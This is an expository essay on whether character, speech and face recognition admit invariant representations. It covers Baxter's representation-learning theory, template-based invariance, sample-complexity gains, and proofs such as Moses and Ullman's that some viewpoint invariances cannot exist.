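# Whether character, speech and face recognition admit invariant representations

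## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A handwritten "A" that leans a few degrees is still an "A". After seeing an unfamiliar letter once, most people could recognize it tilted, slightly larger or in someone else's handwriting. An invariant representation is a recoding of an image or sound that changes little under such variations but still distinguishes different letters, words or faces. A machine with one could learn a new letter from very few samples, and if the brain has one, that would help explain why people can. Baxter (1994) argued in a Flinders University doctoral thesis, *Learning Internal Representations*, that such recodings plausibly exist for characters, speech and faces, but that only experiment could settle the matter.

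Learning a new category from a single example is called one-shot learning. People's ability to do this is easy to measure for letters. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) describes a test that uses Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. A participant sees one image of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20 images of letters from the same alphabet. Someone guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, and the paper treats this as an upper bound on human error because the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to do well.

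### Tasks, environments and representations

A category (or class) is whatever the learner must recognise, such as one character, one word or one person's face. A task is a single recognition problem. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) gives the example of telling "A" from all other characters as one task, telling "B" from all other characters as another, and so on. Formally, a task is a probability distribution over pairs of an image and an answer, where the answer is 1 if the image shows the task's character and 0 if it does not. Baxter's 1995 conference paper, *Learning Internal Representations*, describes one way to build this distribution, which is to draw an image of the character half the time and an image of something else the other half.

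The environment is the set of related tasks that a learner may meet, together with the probability of meeting each. Environments can be very large. The thesis puts the number of characters in the thousands, including Japanese kanji, the number of words in all languages in the millions, and the number of faces at the world's population, then about five billion. No learner will train on all of them, so it must also do well on those it has not seen.

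Baxter splits the learner into two parts. The representation, *f*, maps an input *x* to a point in another space, *V*, and the output function, *g*, maps that point to an answer, *g*(*f*(*x*)). The representation stays fixed across tasks, while the learner chooses *g* separately for each task from a set of candidates, *G*. In a neural network, *f* could be every layer except the last, and *g* the last layer. A representation is good for an environment if, for a task drawn at random from that environment, *G* very probably contains some *g* that makes *g*(*f*(*x*)) right nearly all the time.

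A category-preserving transformation changes an input without changing its category, as a slight tilt does to a letter. It is a shared transformation if it applies in the same way to every category in the environment. The orbit of an input is the set of all inputs that a family of transformations can produce from it, such as every rotated copy of one particular "A".

Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015), in *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning*, call a representation invariant if it gives any two inputs on the same orbit the same value. A function that gives every input the same value meets this definition, so they also require selectivity, which means that two inputs may share a value only if they lie on the same orbit. Recognition needs a slightly looser version, because two people's "A"s belong together even though they are not rotated copies of each other and so lie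 on different orbits. For recognition, selectivity means giving different categories different representations, and an invariant representation is one that changes little under category-preserving transformations while still separating the categories.

### Baxter's argument

In Section 3.2 of the thesis, Baxter first asks whether the environments that learners meet in practice have representations at all, starting with characters. Some transformations, the simplest being small rotations, leave a character recognisably the same. These transformations seem to be the same for every character. For example, the rule that tilts an "A" by five degrees also tilts a kanji by five degrees, and neither loses its identity. Baxter offers this premise as a plausible hypothesis, without data, and concludes that there exists a representation *f* from images into *V* whose value stays "relatively unchanged"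 when one of these transformations acts on a character.

A machine that straightens letters shows how the two are connected. Baxter points out that a preprocessing stage that finds and removes small rotations, changes of size and shifts of position would help with recognising every character. The stage would work without identifying the character first, so it could also straighten a letter the system had never been taught. If each character instead had its own list of harmless changes, a representation could still account for all the lists, but it would have to contain each one separately, and practice on "A" would not help with a new letter.

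Other researchers arrived at much the same premise. Miller, Matsakis and Viola (2000), in *Learning from One Example Through Shared Densities on Transforms*, gave the example of the euro sign, then new, which people typically recognised in a wide variety of styles after seeing it once. They explained this by saying that people already know how handwritten symbols vary, and proposed that many classes may share one probability distribution over transformations. Thrun and Mitchell (1995), in *Learning One More Thing*, used a learned model of the domain's invariances to transfer knowledge from old tasks to new ones when recognising objects in colour images.

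Baxter briefly extends the argument to speech and faces. Individual words, Baxter writes, all seem to be invariant under the same kinds of transformations. Elsewhere in the thesis, Baxter gives the example of a small shift in time. The shifted recording is very different from the original when the two are compared sample by sample, but it sounds almost the same to a listener. Baxter names no transformation for faces, but Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues (2013) suggest some in *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity*, including distance, viewpoint and expression.

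The premise is less secure for faces than for letters. Tilting a flat letter moves the pixels by the same rule, whatever the letter. Turning a head changes the picture in a way that depends on the depth of the nose and the shape of the cheeks, which a single photograph does not fully show. Anselmi and colleagues remark that rotating an object in three dimensions does not give a group of transformations on its images (a group is a set of changes that can always be combined and undone), and their exact results apply to groups. So turning may have only roughly "the same" effect on every head, though a more similar effect among faces than between faces and, say, cars.

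Baxter's thesis treats the existence of these representations as an empirical question and does not claim to have shown that any exist. It proposes examining the brains of biological learners or trying to learn a representation for the environment concerned. Success by either method would establish that a representation exists. Failure is harder to interpret, because the learner may be faulty or a physiologist may record from the wrong cells. Baxter thought kanji would make a very good test of the learning method, since there are enough characters to train on many and still have plenty left over. The leftover characters would be held-out categories, meaning categories that the experimenter keeps out of training, wholly or in some of their poses, to test what carries over.

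Baxter also infers that the set *G*, from which *g* is chosen, must be small. People learn new words and new written characters from relatively few examples. If a good *f* is already in place, learning a new task only requires choosing *g*, and a learner can do that from few examples only if there are few candidates. People can learn a face from one example, which by the same reasoning suggests that *G* is even smaller. (The formulas relating the size of *G* to the number of examples come from the same thesis.) A simple output function *g* means that *f* does most of the computation.

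This inference holds only if our brains use Baxter's mechanism, a condition the conference paper makes explicit. Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues conjecture that invariance to transformations is the key to learning from few examples, and they have a proof for special cases such as shifts of position. But Baxter needs something closer to the reverse, that learning from few examples implies invariance, and quick learning could have another source. The program that Lake and colleagues built for Omniglot describes a character as a small procedure that assembles it from simpler parts, and it learns about such procedures from recordings of people drawing. Its error rate on the one-shot test was 3.3%, about as good as people, and it did not rely on a fixed recoding that discards tilt and style. People's ability to learn a character from one example is therefore consistent with Baxter's picture but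 is not strong evidence for it.

### Why existence alone is cheap

Taken literally, the claim that an invariant representation exists is almost trivial. The function that takes an image and returns the name of the character in it is invariant, because tilting the image slightly does not change the name, and selective, because different characters have different names. This function exists whenever the categories are well defined, whether or not they share any transformations.

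*Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (Baxter, 2020) gives the example of a detector for the handwritten digit "1". It outputs "yes" for any image of a "1", whatever the position, orientation, noise or writer, and "no" for everything else. A learner equipped with it would need only one example of a "1" to recognise the digit perfectly. The detector doesn't help to tell a "2" from a "7", because it outputs "no" for both. More generally, Baxter argues that with a single task, the best possible bias is one that completely solves the task, so learning a good bias is no different from learning the task.

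Adding more categories does not remove the difficulty as long as the list is closed. In the last chapter of the thesis, Baxter derives a perfect representation for an environment of *N* equally likely categories and linear output functions. It sends every image of a given character to one point and places the *N* points at equal distances from each other, like the corners of an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. The 26 capital letters would need a space of at least 25 dimensions. This is the labelling function again in geometric form. It does not determine where a Cyrillic letter should go. Baxter notes that inputs belonging to no category could all go to the centre of the figure, but then any two Cyrillic letters sent there would be impossible to tell apart.

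A second trivial solution lies at the opposite extreme, and it depends on what "relatively unchanged" means. Baxter acknowledges in a footnote to the thesis that the phrase requires a distance on *V*, and obtains one from the output functions. Two points of *V* are close if the output functions give them similar answers, averaged over the tasks in the environment. Now let *f* pass on the raw image unchanged, and let *G* contain a perfect classifier for every character. Every classifier then gives an upright "A" and a tilted "A" the same answer, so the distance between them is zero and the raw image counts as an invariant representation. The whole difficulty of recognition is now in *G*. The claim must therefore include that *G* is small, though the thesis presents this as a separate inference.

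Both solutions fail because neither makes a new character easier to learn. The claim has content only if *f* works for categories it was not built from, with output functions simple enough to learn from a few examples. Baxter states this aim explicitly. The model concerns a learner that faces a stream of tasks, most of them still unseen, and Baxter regards improving a learner on a fixed set of problems as just ordinary learning. Baxter also allows that an environment may have no small set of useful features, in which case whatever features the learner finds will work poorly.

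### Three questions that need separate answers

**Are the transformations shared?** This question is about characters, words and faces themselves, so one could study it without training anything. The answer is partly a matter of degree. A ring-shaped letter stays the same under any rotation, but a "6" rotated too far becomes a "9", so the two share only the small rotations that Baxter mentions. Miller and colleagues introduce class-independence as an optional simplification of their model, which is fair because the assumption is useful but needs checking for each environment.

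**Can one representation be invariant to the shared transformations and still separate the categories?** These demands can conflict, and exact invariance is sometimes impossible. Miller and colleagues let their program rotate, shear, shift or rescale a test digit by any amount to line it up with stored models of the digits. With 1,000 training examples per digit, this lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 87.3%, because the program squeezed many digits sideways until they matched the model of a "1". An "8" squeezed to a tenth of its width looks much like a "1", so ignoring every change of width discarded information that helps tell the two apart. When they penalized unlikely transformations, accuracy rose to 96.4%.

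**Can a learner find such a representation from only some of the categories?** A good *f* might exist even if no practical training method finds it. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) made sure that all classes shared the same kind of variation by adding it themselves. They randomly rotated images of handwritten Japanese characters, and removed images so that the largest class had 4,828 training examples and the smallest had 5. The trained networks gave fairly stable answers when new examples from the large classes were rotated, but much less stable answers for the small classes, even though the networks had seen thousands of rotations, mostly of other characters.

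## What follows if transformations are shared

If the changes that preserve one character's identity also preserve every other character's, a learner could work out those changes once and reuse them for each new character. Theorists usually measure the benefit by how many fewer labelled examples the learner needs to reach a given accuracy.

### Splitting the cost of the representation

Baxter's main result is for a learner that trains on *n* tasks together, with one representation *f* for all of them and a separate output function *g* for each. The number of examples it needs per task grows as *a* + *b*/*n*, where *a* is the number needed to learn *g* once it has *f*, and *b* is the number needed to learn *f*. In Baxter's version for neural networks, *a* is proportional to the number of features *f* produces, and *b* to the number of adjustable weights in *f*.

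Examples from every task help to choose *f*, so the formula divides *b* among the *n* tasks. Only examples of "A" help to choose the *g* for "A", so each task still needs the full *a*.

The table below shows the results for the made-up values *a* = 100 and *b* = 100,000. It omits constants and the terms for accuracy and confidence, so only comparisons between rows and columns are meaningful.

| Tasks learned together | Examples per task | Total examples | Total if learned separately |
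|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,100 | 100,100 | 100,100 |
| 10 | 10,100 | 101,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 100,100,000 |
| 100,000 | 101 | 10,100,000 | 10,010,000,000 |

With 1,000 tasks, each needs about 500 times fewer examples than it would alone, but the total rises from 100,100 to 200,000 because there are 1,000 output functions to learn as well as *f*. Someone who only wants to recognise "A" therefore gains from training on 999 other characters only if those examples are easier to get than more examples of "A". Baxter makes this point in the thesis and argues that characters, faces and words are favourable cases, since data for many similar tasks are easy to collect.

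*Learning Model Bias* (Baxter, 1996) defines the *n*-task gain as the number of examples a task needs when learned alone, divided by the number it needs when *n* tasks are learned together. It equals (*a* + *b*)/(*a* + *b*/*n*), which lies between 1 and *n*. If most of the learning goes into *f*, so that *b* is much larger than *a*, the gain is close to *n* until *b*/*n* shrinks to around the size of *a*. If *f* passes on the raw image unchanged, *b* is zero, the tasks have nothing to share and the gain is 1.

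Baxter also proved a lower bound, which shows that the shape of the formula is not just the result of a loose proof. For networks built from units that output only +1 or −1, any learning algorithm given many fewer examples per task than the formula gives will fail on some set of *n* tasks.

### Will the representation work for a new character?

So far the learner only has to do well on the *n* tasks it trained on. Baxter's claim about characters also requires *f* to work for characters the learner has never seen. To guarantee this, Baxter's theorem requires the number of training tasks to grow in proportion to *b*. With the numbers above, that means about 100,000 characters. Only a few thousand kanji are in everyday use, too few for the guarantee to apply.

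If the tasks did exist, learning them together could still be worthwhile. Learning 100,000 tasks together would take 10.1 million examples, about as many as learning 101 tasks separately, and each later task would then need 100 examples instead of 100,100.

Baxter admits that the bound is "rather depressingly large" but attributes its size to a worst-case analysis, since the theorem has to hold for every possible environment, including ones much less regular than handwriting. Baxter adds that nobody had shown that so many tasks are necessary, and suggests that the bound may be loose because it ignores how small the set of output functions is. Baxter also cites an experiment in which features trained on 400 kanji worked for about 2,600 others, although the network had several hundred thousand parameters.

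A small calculation supports the view that the bound is loose. Suppose there is only one candidate representation, so the learner only needs to estimate its average error over tasks. With the constants in Baxter's theorem, the learner needs about 130,000 tasks to get within 0.1 of the true average with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, gives about 185 if the learner can measure its error on each task exactly. Most of that gap comes from the method of proof and has nothing to do with characters. But a loose bound is not evidence that a few hundred characters are enough, and that evidence has to come from experiments.

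The theorem also has conditions that are easy to overlook:

- New tasks must come from the same environment, with the same probabilities, as the training tasks. Training on kanji gives no guarantee for Arabic letters unless the environment included both.
- The candidates for *f* must include a good one, and the learner must find it. The theorem only says that performance on the training tasks will be close to performance on new ones, and both could be bad.
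- The guarantee is about the average. If the average error on new tasks is 1%, up to one new task in ten could still have an error of 10% or more.

Transformations appear nowhere in this list or in the proof. The theorem applies to any environment whose tasks share a good *f*, whatever the reason. Shared transformations are one reason to expect such an *f*, and they may also make *b* smaller, since a learner that already accounts for how characters tilt has less to learn.

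Baxter tested the theory on a toy problem in which the shared transformation is known exactly. Each input was a string of ten 0s and 1s containing between one and four 1s, which gives 385 possible inputs. Every task depended only on the number of 1s, so reordering the string never changed the answer. There are 14 such tasks, excluding the two with a constant answer. Baxter reports that the number of examples needed per task fell as the number of tasks rose.

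After training on one task with 131 examples, the network answered that task perfectly, but its representation lumped together the strings with two, three and four 1s, because the task did not require telling them apart. With five tasks and 31 examples of each, the four kinds of string were well separated but still spread out. With 13 tasks and the same number of examples per task, each kind of string formed its own tight cluster. The network learned the invariance without anyone building it in, but it needed several tasks to become selective as well. It had the advantage of an environment with only 14 tasks, so 13 draws probably covered more than half of them.

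### A distance defined by the tasks

Comparing two images pixel by pixel is a poor way to tell whether they show the same character, because a shifted "A" can differ from the original "A" in more pixels than a "B" in the original position does. Baxter's thesis therefore uses the tasks to define the distance between two images, as it does for points of *V*.

Baxter calls the resulting distance the canonical distortion measure. If *h*(*x*) is the correct answer to a task for input *x*, the distance between *x* and *x′* is

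ρ(*x*, *x′*) = the average of (*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x′*))² over all tasks *h*, weighted by how likely each task is.

Suppose an environment has 3,018 equally likely characters, the number of kanji in the database that Baxter later used, and each task outputs 1 for its own character and 0 for everything else. Two images of the same character get the same output from every task, so the distance between them is zero, however differently they are written. Images of two different characters get different outputs only from the tasks for those two characters. The distance between them is therefore 2/3,018, or about 0.00066, whether the characters differ by one stroke or look nothing alike.

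The distance between two images depends on the tasks in the environment as well as on the images, so tilting a character leaves the distance at zero only if no task depends on the tilt. If we add an equally likely task of deciding whether the character leans to the right, an upright "A" and a right-leaning "A" have different answers on one task in 3,019, and their distance is no longer zero.

One of the thesis's examples shows how the measure can reveal a shared transformation that nobody has named. The inputs are numbers between −1 and 1, and the tasks are all the functions *cx*², with *c* equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. Baxter uses the absolute difference between answers instead of its square, and the distance between *x* and *y* comes out as half of |*x*² − *y*²|. For example, 0.5 and 0.6 are 0.055 apart. Changing the sign of an input never changes the answer on any task, so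 a number and its negative, such as 0.5 and −0.5, are at distance zero.

Baxter and Bartlett proved in *The Canonical Distortion Measure in Feature Space and 1-NN Classification* that this distance, ρ, is the best possible one for nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new image the label of the closest stored example. The method makes a mistake when the two images have different correct labels. Averaged over tasks, the chance of this is exactly the distance ρ between them, so choosing the stored example with the smallest ρ minimises the average error. With the exact distance, one stored example of each character would be enough to recognise all its other images without error.

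They also showed that if every task's answer is a weighted sum of the same features, ρ is the ordinary squared distance between the two inputs' features, after a fixed stretching of the axes. In that case, a good representation *f* and a good distance are nearly the same thing.

A learner that knows the exact distance for all 3,018 characters can already tell them apart, and Baxter concedes that finding a good distance for such environments is equivalent to solving the learning problem. The distance is useful only if the learner can estimate it from some of the characters and then apply it to the rest.

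Baxter and Bartlett also gave a theorem about this. Unlike in the earlier theorem, the number of tasks required does not depend on how complicated the candidate distances are, so nothing like *b* appears. But the theorem measures error by the squared difference between the learned and the true distance, and in this environment the true distances are tiny. A "distance" that is always zero has a squared error below 0.00000044. To rule out this useless answer, the theorem has to be applied at least at that accuracy, and with 95% confidence it then requires more than 700 trillion tasks. In their own experiment, Baxter and Bartlett learned features for some of the characters and computed the distance from those, rather than learning it directly.

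### Stored transformations of old objects

Baxter's learner uses labelled examples to learn which changes do not affect the label. Anselmi, Poggio and colleagues suggest that a learner could do this without labels, by watching objects move. In their theory, the learner builds an invariant representation of an object it has seen only once by using stored views of unrelated objects.

It compares images by their inner product, which means multiplying the two images pixel by pixel and adding up the results. The stored images are called templates. Let *I* be a new image, *t* a template and *T* a transformation, such as a shift. The theory rests on the identity

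⟨*TI*, *t*⟩ = ⟨*I*, *T*⁻¹*t*⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product and *T*⁻¹ undoes *T*. Shifting the image to the right and comparing it with the template gives the same number as leaving the image alone and shifting the template to the left. To know how a new image would compare with a template under every possible shift, the system therefore doesn't need to see the new image shift. It only needs to have stored the template in every shifted position.

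The identity holds only if the *T* on the left, which acts on the new object, is the same transformation as the *T* on the right, which acts on an old one. If each object shifted according to its own rule, views of old objects would give no information about a new one.

A ring of four pixels illustrates the theory. A shift moves each pixel value one place round the ring, and the last value goes back to the start. If the template is (1, 0, 0, 0), its four stored positions are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Their inner products with the image (1, 2, 0, 0) are 1, 2, 0 and 0. If the image shifts to (0, 1, 2, 0), the products become 0, 1, 2 and 0, which are the same numbers in a different order. A system that ignores the order and keeps the collection {0, 0, 1, 2} therefore has a description of the image that no shift can alter. Anselmi and colleagues call this a signature.

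Invariance is the easy half. The image (1, 0, 2, 0) is not a shifted copy of (1, 2, 0, 0), because its two bright pixels are on opposite sides of the ring and not next to each other. But it also gives {0, 0, 1, 2}. The template has only one bright pixel, so it picks up which brightness values occur and misses how they are arranged. More templates solve the problem:

| Template | Image (1, 2, 0, 0) | Image (1, 0, 2, 0) | Image (2, 1, 0, 0) |
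|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 2 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| (1, 2, 0, 0) | 0, 2, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 2, 4 | 0, 1, 4, 4 |

The template (1, 1, 0, 0) separates the first two images. It can't separate the first image from the third, its mirror image, because the template looks the same in a mirror. The lopsided template (1, 2, 0, 0) can separate them. A reader of English needs the same ability to tell "b" from "d".

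Anselmi and colleagues prove that the number of templates a system needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of orbits it must tell apart. By their formula, at a fixed precision and a 5% setting for the error parameter, separating five billion orbits takes about 2.3 times as many templates as separating 3,018. The formula contains an unspecified constant, so it gives this ratio but not the number of templates. It also counts orbits and not categories, so two people's "A"s will usually get different signatures and a classifier still has to learn that both are "A"s. The canonical distortion measure puts all "A"s at distance zero, but it uses the labels to do so.

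Instead of keeping the whole collection of products, a system can store a few summary numbers that do not depend on the products' order. Anselmi and colleagues (2015) prove that averaging any measurement over all the transformed versions of an image gives an invariant number, because a further transformation only reorders the terms. The choice of measurement still affects selectivity. In the second row of the table, the plain average of the products is 1.5 for all three images, since it reflects only their total brightness. The sum of the squared products distinguishes the first image from the second (14 versus 10), as does the largest product (3 versus 2). Artificial vision networks commonly take such averages or maxima, a step called pooling, and the theory offers an explanation of why that helps.

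The exact results rest on strong assumptions. The transformations must form a compact group, which roughly means one that stays within a bounded set. Shifts round a ring and rotations of a flat picture qualify, but shifts along an endless line do not. A real system also sees an object only through a limited window, from which the object can disappear, so exact invariance requires the inner products of image and template to be zero for all shifts beyond the window's range. The transformations must preserve inner products, so images must first be rescaled to a standard brightness and contrast. Finally, the system must have stored the whole range of transformations for each template.

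Anselmi and colleagues suggest that a brain could gather these stored views from ordinary experience. When an object moves, successive images usually show the same object, so nobody has to label them as belonging together. For changes that do not form a group, such as a head turning, they claim only approximate invariance, and only if the templates resemble the new object.

### How many examples an invariance saves

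The same researchers give a simple argument for the size of the gain. Suppose an object fills a square of 20 by 20 pixels and can appear anywhere in an image of 100 by 100 pixels with a plain background. The classifier is linear, so it adds up the pixels with fixed weights and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. The number of examples it needs is proportional to the number of dimensions the images occupy.

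An object that always appears in the centre occupies 400 dimensions, one for each of its pixels, while an object that can appear anywhere occupies all 10,000. From examples of the object in the top left corner, the classifier learns only the weights of the pixels there, so it has to learn the object again in every other position. There are 25 positions that don't overlap, so centring the object first cuts the number of examples by a factor of 25. In general, the factor is the square of the ratio of the image's width to the object's width.

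This is a large saving, but the comparison is with a poor learner. A linear classifier on raw pixels takes no account of which pixels are neighbours, and few people would now use one for this job. The argument also works much better for shifts than for other changes. Anselmi and colleagues note that small deformations have a much milder effect on the number of dimensions, because a slightly deformed image still overlaps heavily with the original. The slight tilts in Baxter's example are more like small deformations than shifts, so by this count, invariance to them would save fewer examples.

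An experiment by Anselmi and colleagues suggests that other kinds of variation can also make recognition harder to learn. They rendered pictures from three-dimensional models of cars and aeroplanes and trained a nearest-neighbour classifier to tell the two apart. In one version, position, size, lighting and viewpoint varied freely, and in the other they were the same in every picture. With the standardised pictures, the classifier did well after seeing a single image of each kind. Because the researchers standardised the pictures themselves, using the known three-dimensional models, the result shows how easy the task becomes for a system that already has the invariance, but not whether a system could acquire it.

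Later theory gives more exact figures. *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (Tahmasebi and Jegelka, 2023) analyzes a standard method that predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. It proves matching upper and lower limits on the error when the correct answer is invariant to a known group of transformations. If the group is finite, building the invariance into the method has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by the size of the group. For the ring of four pixels, 1,000 examples would be as useful as 4,000. If the group is continuous, like rotation through every angle, the gain is greater because the data behave as if they had fewer dimensions.

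In this theorem, Tahmasebi and Jegelka's learner knows the group beforehand, whereas Baxter's learner has to use the examples counted by *b* to discover what the tasks have in common. The theorem also requires the answer to stay exactly the same under every transformation in the group. Rotating handwritten digits breaks this condition, because a rotated "6" can become a "9". Limiting the rotations to a few degrees avoids this problem, but the limited rotations no longer form a group, because enough small rotations in a row add up to a large one.

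## Proofs that some invariances cannot exist

Knowing the right transformations reduces the number of training examples needed only if a representation can be invariant to them and still distinguish the categories. For some sets of transformations, it has been proved that no such representation exists.

### Small rotations add up

Suppose *f* gives exactly the same value to any image and to a copy of it rotated by up to 10 degrees. Rotating a "6" by 10 degrees then leaves *f* unchanged, and so does rotating the tilted "6" by another 10 degrees, because it is also an image. After 18 of these rotations the "6" has become a "9", so *f* gives both digits the same value. If the limit is one degree, the same argument takes 180 rotations. *Learning Invariances using the Marginal Likelihood* (van der Wilk, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) states the general rule that a function strictly invariant to some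 transformations is also invariant to every combination of them.

The argument loses its force if *f* may change a little. If each 10-degree step moves the representation by at most *d*, the "6" and the "9" lie at most 18*d* apart. For them to be a distance of 1 apart, at least one step must move the representation by at least 1/18 (about 0.056). Suppose every step moves it by exactly that much, and a classifier picks whichever of the upright "6" and the upright "9" is nearer. A "6" tilted by 80 degrees is at most about 0.44 from the upright "6" and at least about 0.56 from the upright "9", so the classifier gets it right. It therefore matters a great deal that Baxter wrote "relatively unchanged" and not "unchanged".

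Van der Wilk and colleagues build the same leeway into a definition, which they call insensitivity. They draw a transformation *t* at random from a probability distribution and require that

P([*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*(*x*))]² > *L*) < ε,

so large changes in *f* must be rare under the transformations that are likely to occur. Averaging a measurement over all the rotated copies of an image, as in the theory of Anselmi and colleagues, gives a "6" and a "9" the same value, because they have the same rotated copies. Suppose we average only over tilts of up to 30 degrees either way. A "6" and a copy tilted by 10 degrees share five-sixths of the tilts in their averages, so their values will be similar. The "6" and the "9" share none, so their values are free to differ. The penalty on unlikely transformations that rescued the digit classifier of Miller and colleagues works on the same principle. Someone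 still has to choose the distribution, though a program can also learn it from data.

In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved a lower limit on the error of a strictly invariant classifier. Such a classifier must give every image on an orbit the same label, so the best it can do is choose the most common correct label on that orbit and get the other images wrong. They tested this with a network exactly invariant to quarter turns and mirror reflections. If "6" and "9" make up a fifth of all digits and are perfect rotations of each other, the network must get at least half of them wrong, which is at least 10% of all digits.

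| Digits | Network | Correct on "6" | Correct on "9" | Correct on all digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | Ordinary | 94.9% | 96.1% | 96.6% |
| Printed | Invariant | 63.1% | 76.2% | 92.5% |
| Handwritten | Ordinary | 98.0% | 96.8% | 98.2% |
| Handwritten | Invariant | 93.7% | 95.3% | 96.2% |

The invariant network did better than the limit on printed digits, probably because a rotated "9" is not quite a "6" in some fonts. The two digits differ more in handwriting, and accuracy on them fell by only a few points. Accuracy fell further on the handwritten "2", from 98.6% to 91.8%, because a reflected "2" resembles a "5".

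Other researchers have met the same problem when grouping digits without labels. In *Rotation and Translation Invariant Representation Learning with Implicit Neural Representations* (2023), grouping worked poorly for "6" and "9", and removing the "9"s raised the accuracy significantly. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025), which uses quarter turns, and *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026), which uses turns of 36 degrees, leave out the "9"s from the start. This is a sensible way to test a method, but it changes the data to fit the invariance.

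Wang and colleagues also found that an invariance can hurt classification even when no two categories share an orbit. Suppose the third coordinate alone determines the labels of four points in space: positive for one category, negative for the other. A linear classifier can separate them. If it must ignore the sign of the third coordinate, only the first two coordinates can help, and the points can be arranged so that these form a square with matching labels at opposite corners. No straight line separates the categories, so the classifier gets at most three of the four points right. The four points are still distinct, so a more complicated classifier could separate them. This matters for Baxter's claim, which needs *G* to be small, because an invariance that keeps the categories distinct may still leave them arranged so that no simple *g* can separate them.

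### Viewpoint and the chain of objects

Recognising a solid object after it turns is harder than recognising a tilted letter. Moses and Ullman (1992) proved in *Limitations of Non Model-Based Recognition Schemes* that any function invariant to viewpoint for all three-dimensional objects must give every image the same value, so it cannot distinguish between objects.

The proof treats an object as a set of points in space, and an image as the pattern those points make when projected straight onto a flat screen, at any scale. If two objects share even one image, an invariant *f* must have the same value for every image of both. Any object of 50 points can be turned into any other in 50 steps, each moving one point to the position of its counterpart in the other object. A viewer looking along the line between the point's old and new positions sees no change, so the objects before and after each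 step share an image and have the same value of *f*. The two original objects must therefore have the same value of *f* as well.

An invariant cannot distinguish objects by their number of points either. A viewer looking along the line through two points of an object sees them as one, so the object shares a view with an object that has one fewer point.

Requiring *f* to be right from every direction may be too strict, since people also misjudge objects from odd angles. A cube seen corner-on, for example, can look like a flat hexagon. Moses and Ullman therefore allowed *f* to be wrong from some directions and showed that it must still be constant if the bad directions cover less than about 14% of all viewing directions. Intuitively, an error at one shared view breaks only one link, and a point can be moved to its destination by many other routes, each with its own shared views. However, the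 14% must include the bad directions of all sufficiently similar objects as well as those of the object itself. The theorem may therefore not apply to a function whose errors fall in quite different places for nearly identical objects, though Moses and Ullman think it reasonable to assume that similar objects have similar bad views.

They also considered functions that are only roughly constant for each object. The ranges of values for some objects must overlap, because otherwise one could replace each range with a single number and get an exactly invariant function, which the theorem forbids. Even so, if *f* varies by at most *d* over all views of one object, two objects of 50 points could have values as much as 51*d* apart, since the chain between them contains 51 objects. Such an *f* may not distinguish neighbours in the chain but may still separate objects at opposite ends.

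Moses and Ullman's theorem applies to functions that stay the same whatever the objects, so it applies to Baxter's *f*, which is fixed before a new task arrives. It does not apply to recognisers whose function depends on the particular objects they have to recognise, which Moses and Ullman call model-based. They show that for any given set of objects a model-based recogniser can be as discriminating as possible. Baxter's learner can get round the theorem because *g* may differ for each object. After seeing a front view and a side view of a new object, it can learn to accept both, even if *f* puts them far apart. But this requires several views, so it doesn't explain learning from a single view.

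### Restricting the class of objects

The theorem concerns universal invariance, which has to work for every possible object. A class-based invariance only has to work for objects of one kind, such as faces, and may behave arbitrarily on everything else. This requirement is weaker, but sometimes it still cannot be met.

Faces can naturally be defined as all shapes sufficiently close to an average face. Moses and Ullman showed that any viewpoint-invariant function for such a class is still constant. The chain argument also works with smaller moves, because each altered shape can stay close to the average. A nonconstant invariant therefore requires some exact regularity that every member of the class obeys, not just rough similarity.

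Left-right symmetry makes some invariance possible. Suppose a face has its outer eye corners 9 centimetres apart and its mouth corners 5 centimetres apart, with both pairs symmetric about the middle of the face. If the head turns by 40 degrees, the distances in the picture shrink to about 6.9 and 3.8 centimetres, but their ratio stays at 1.8 because turning shortens both by the same factor. Moses and Ullman proved that an exactly invariant function for symmetric objects can use only these ratios, so it could not use the height of the eyes or how far the nostrils stick out. The ratios are undefined in exact profile, where the two corners of each pair fall on the same point, and a smile changes them by widening the mouth.

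*When Is It Possible to Identify 3D Objects from Single Images* (Basri and Moses, 1998) develops algebraic tests that determine whether a single image is enough to identify the members of a given class of objects, and which views are useless for identifying them. In general, there is a trade-off between how many objects a function can distinguish and how many images it can recognise them from.

Moses and Ullman proved that a function invariant to both viewpoint and lighting, for all objects made of small matte patches, is also constant, even though shading carries extra information about shape. For a suitable class of objects, however, a function can be invariant to the direction of the light. For example, suppose every object in a class has two patches that face the same way. The ratio of their brightness is the same under any distant lamp that reaches them, because it depends only on what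 fraction of the light each patch reflects. A mole, for instance, stays darker than the skin beside it by the same factor.

No representation of faces can be exactly invariant to viewpoint and also distinguish every possible face. An approximate one might still be good enough for the faces that exist. The proof's chains pass through hybrids with one person's eyes and another's chin, most of which match no real person. A learner could use the way features go together in real faces to guess the side view from the front view, and usually be right. People recognise upright faces from new viewpoints better than inverted ones, which suggests that they use this kind of class-specific knowledge. The theorem is also about points, and Moses and Ullman note that it does not directly cover contours and surfaces unless the recogniser first reduces them to points.

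A recognition method can also drop the requirement that each object have a fixed value. *Learning View Generalization Functions* (2007) proposes learning a function that takes one or more training views of an object and a new image, and estimates the probability that they match. Two views of one head can then be a likely match without an invariant function *f* mapping them to the same point.

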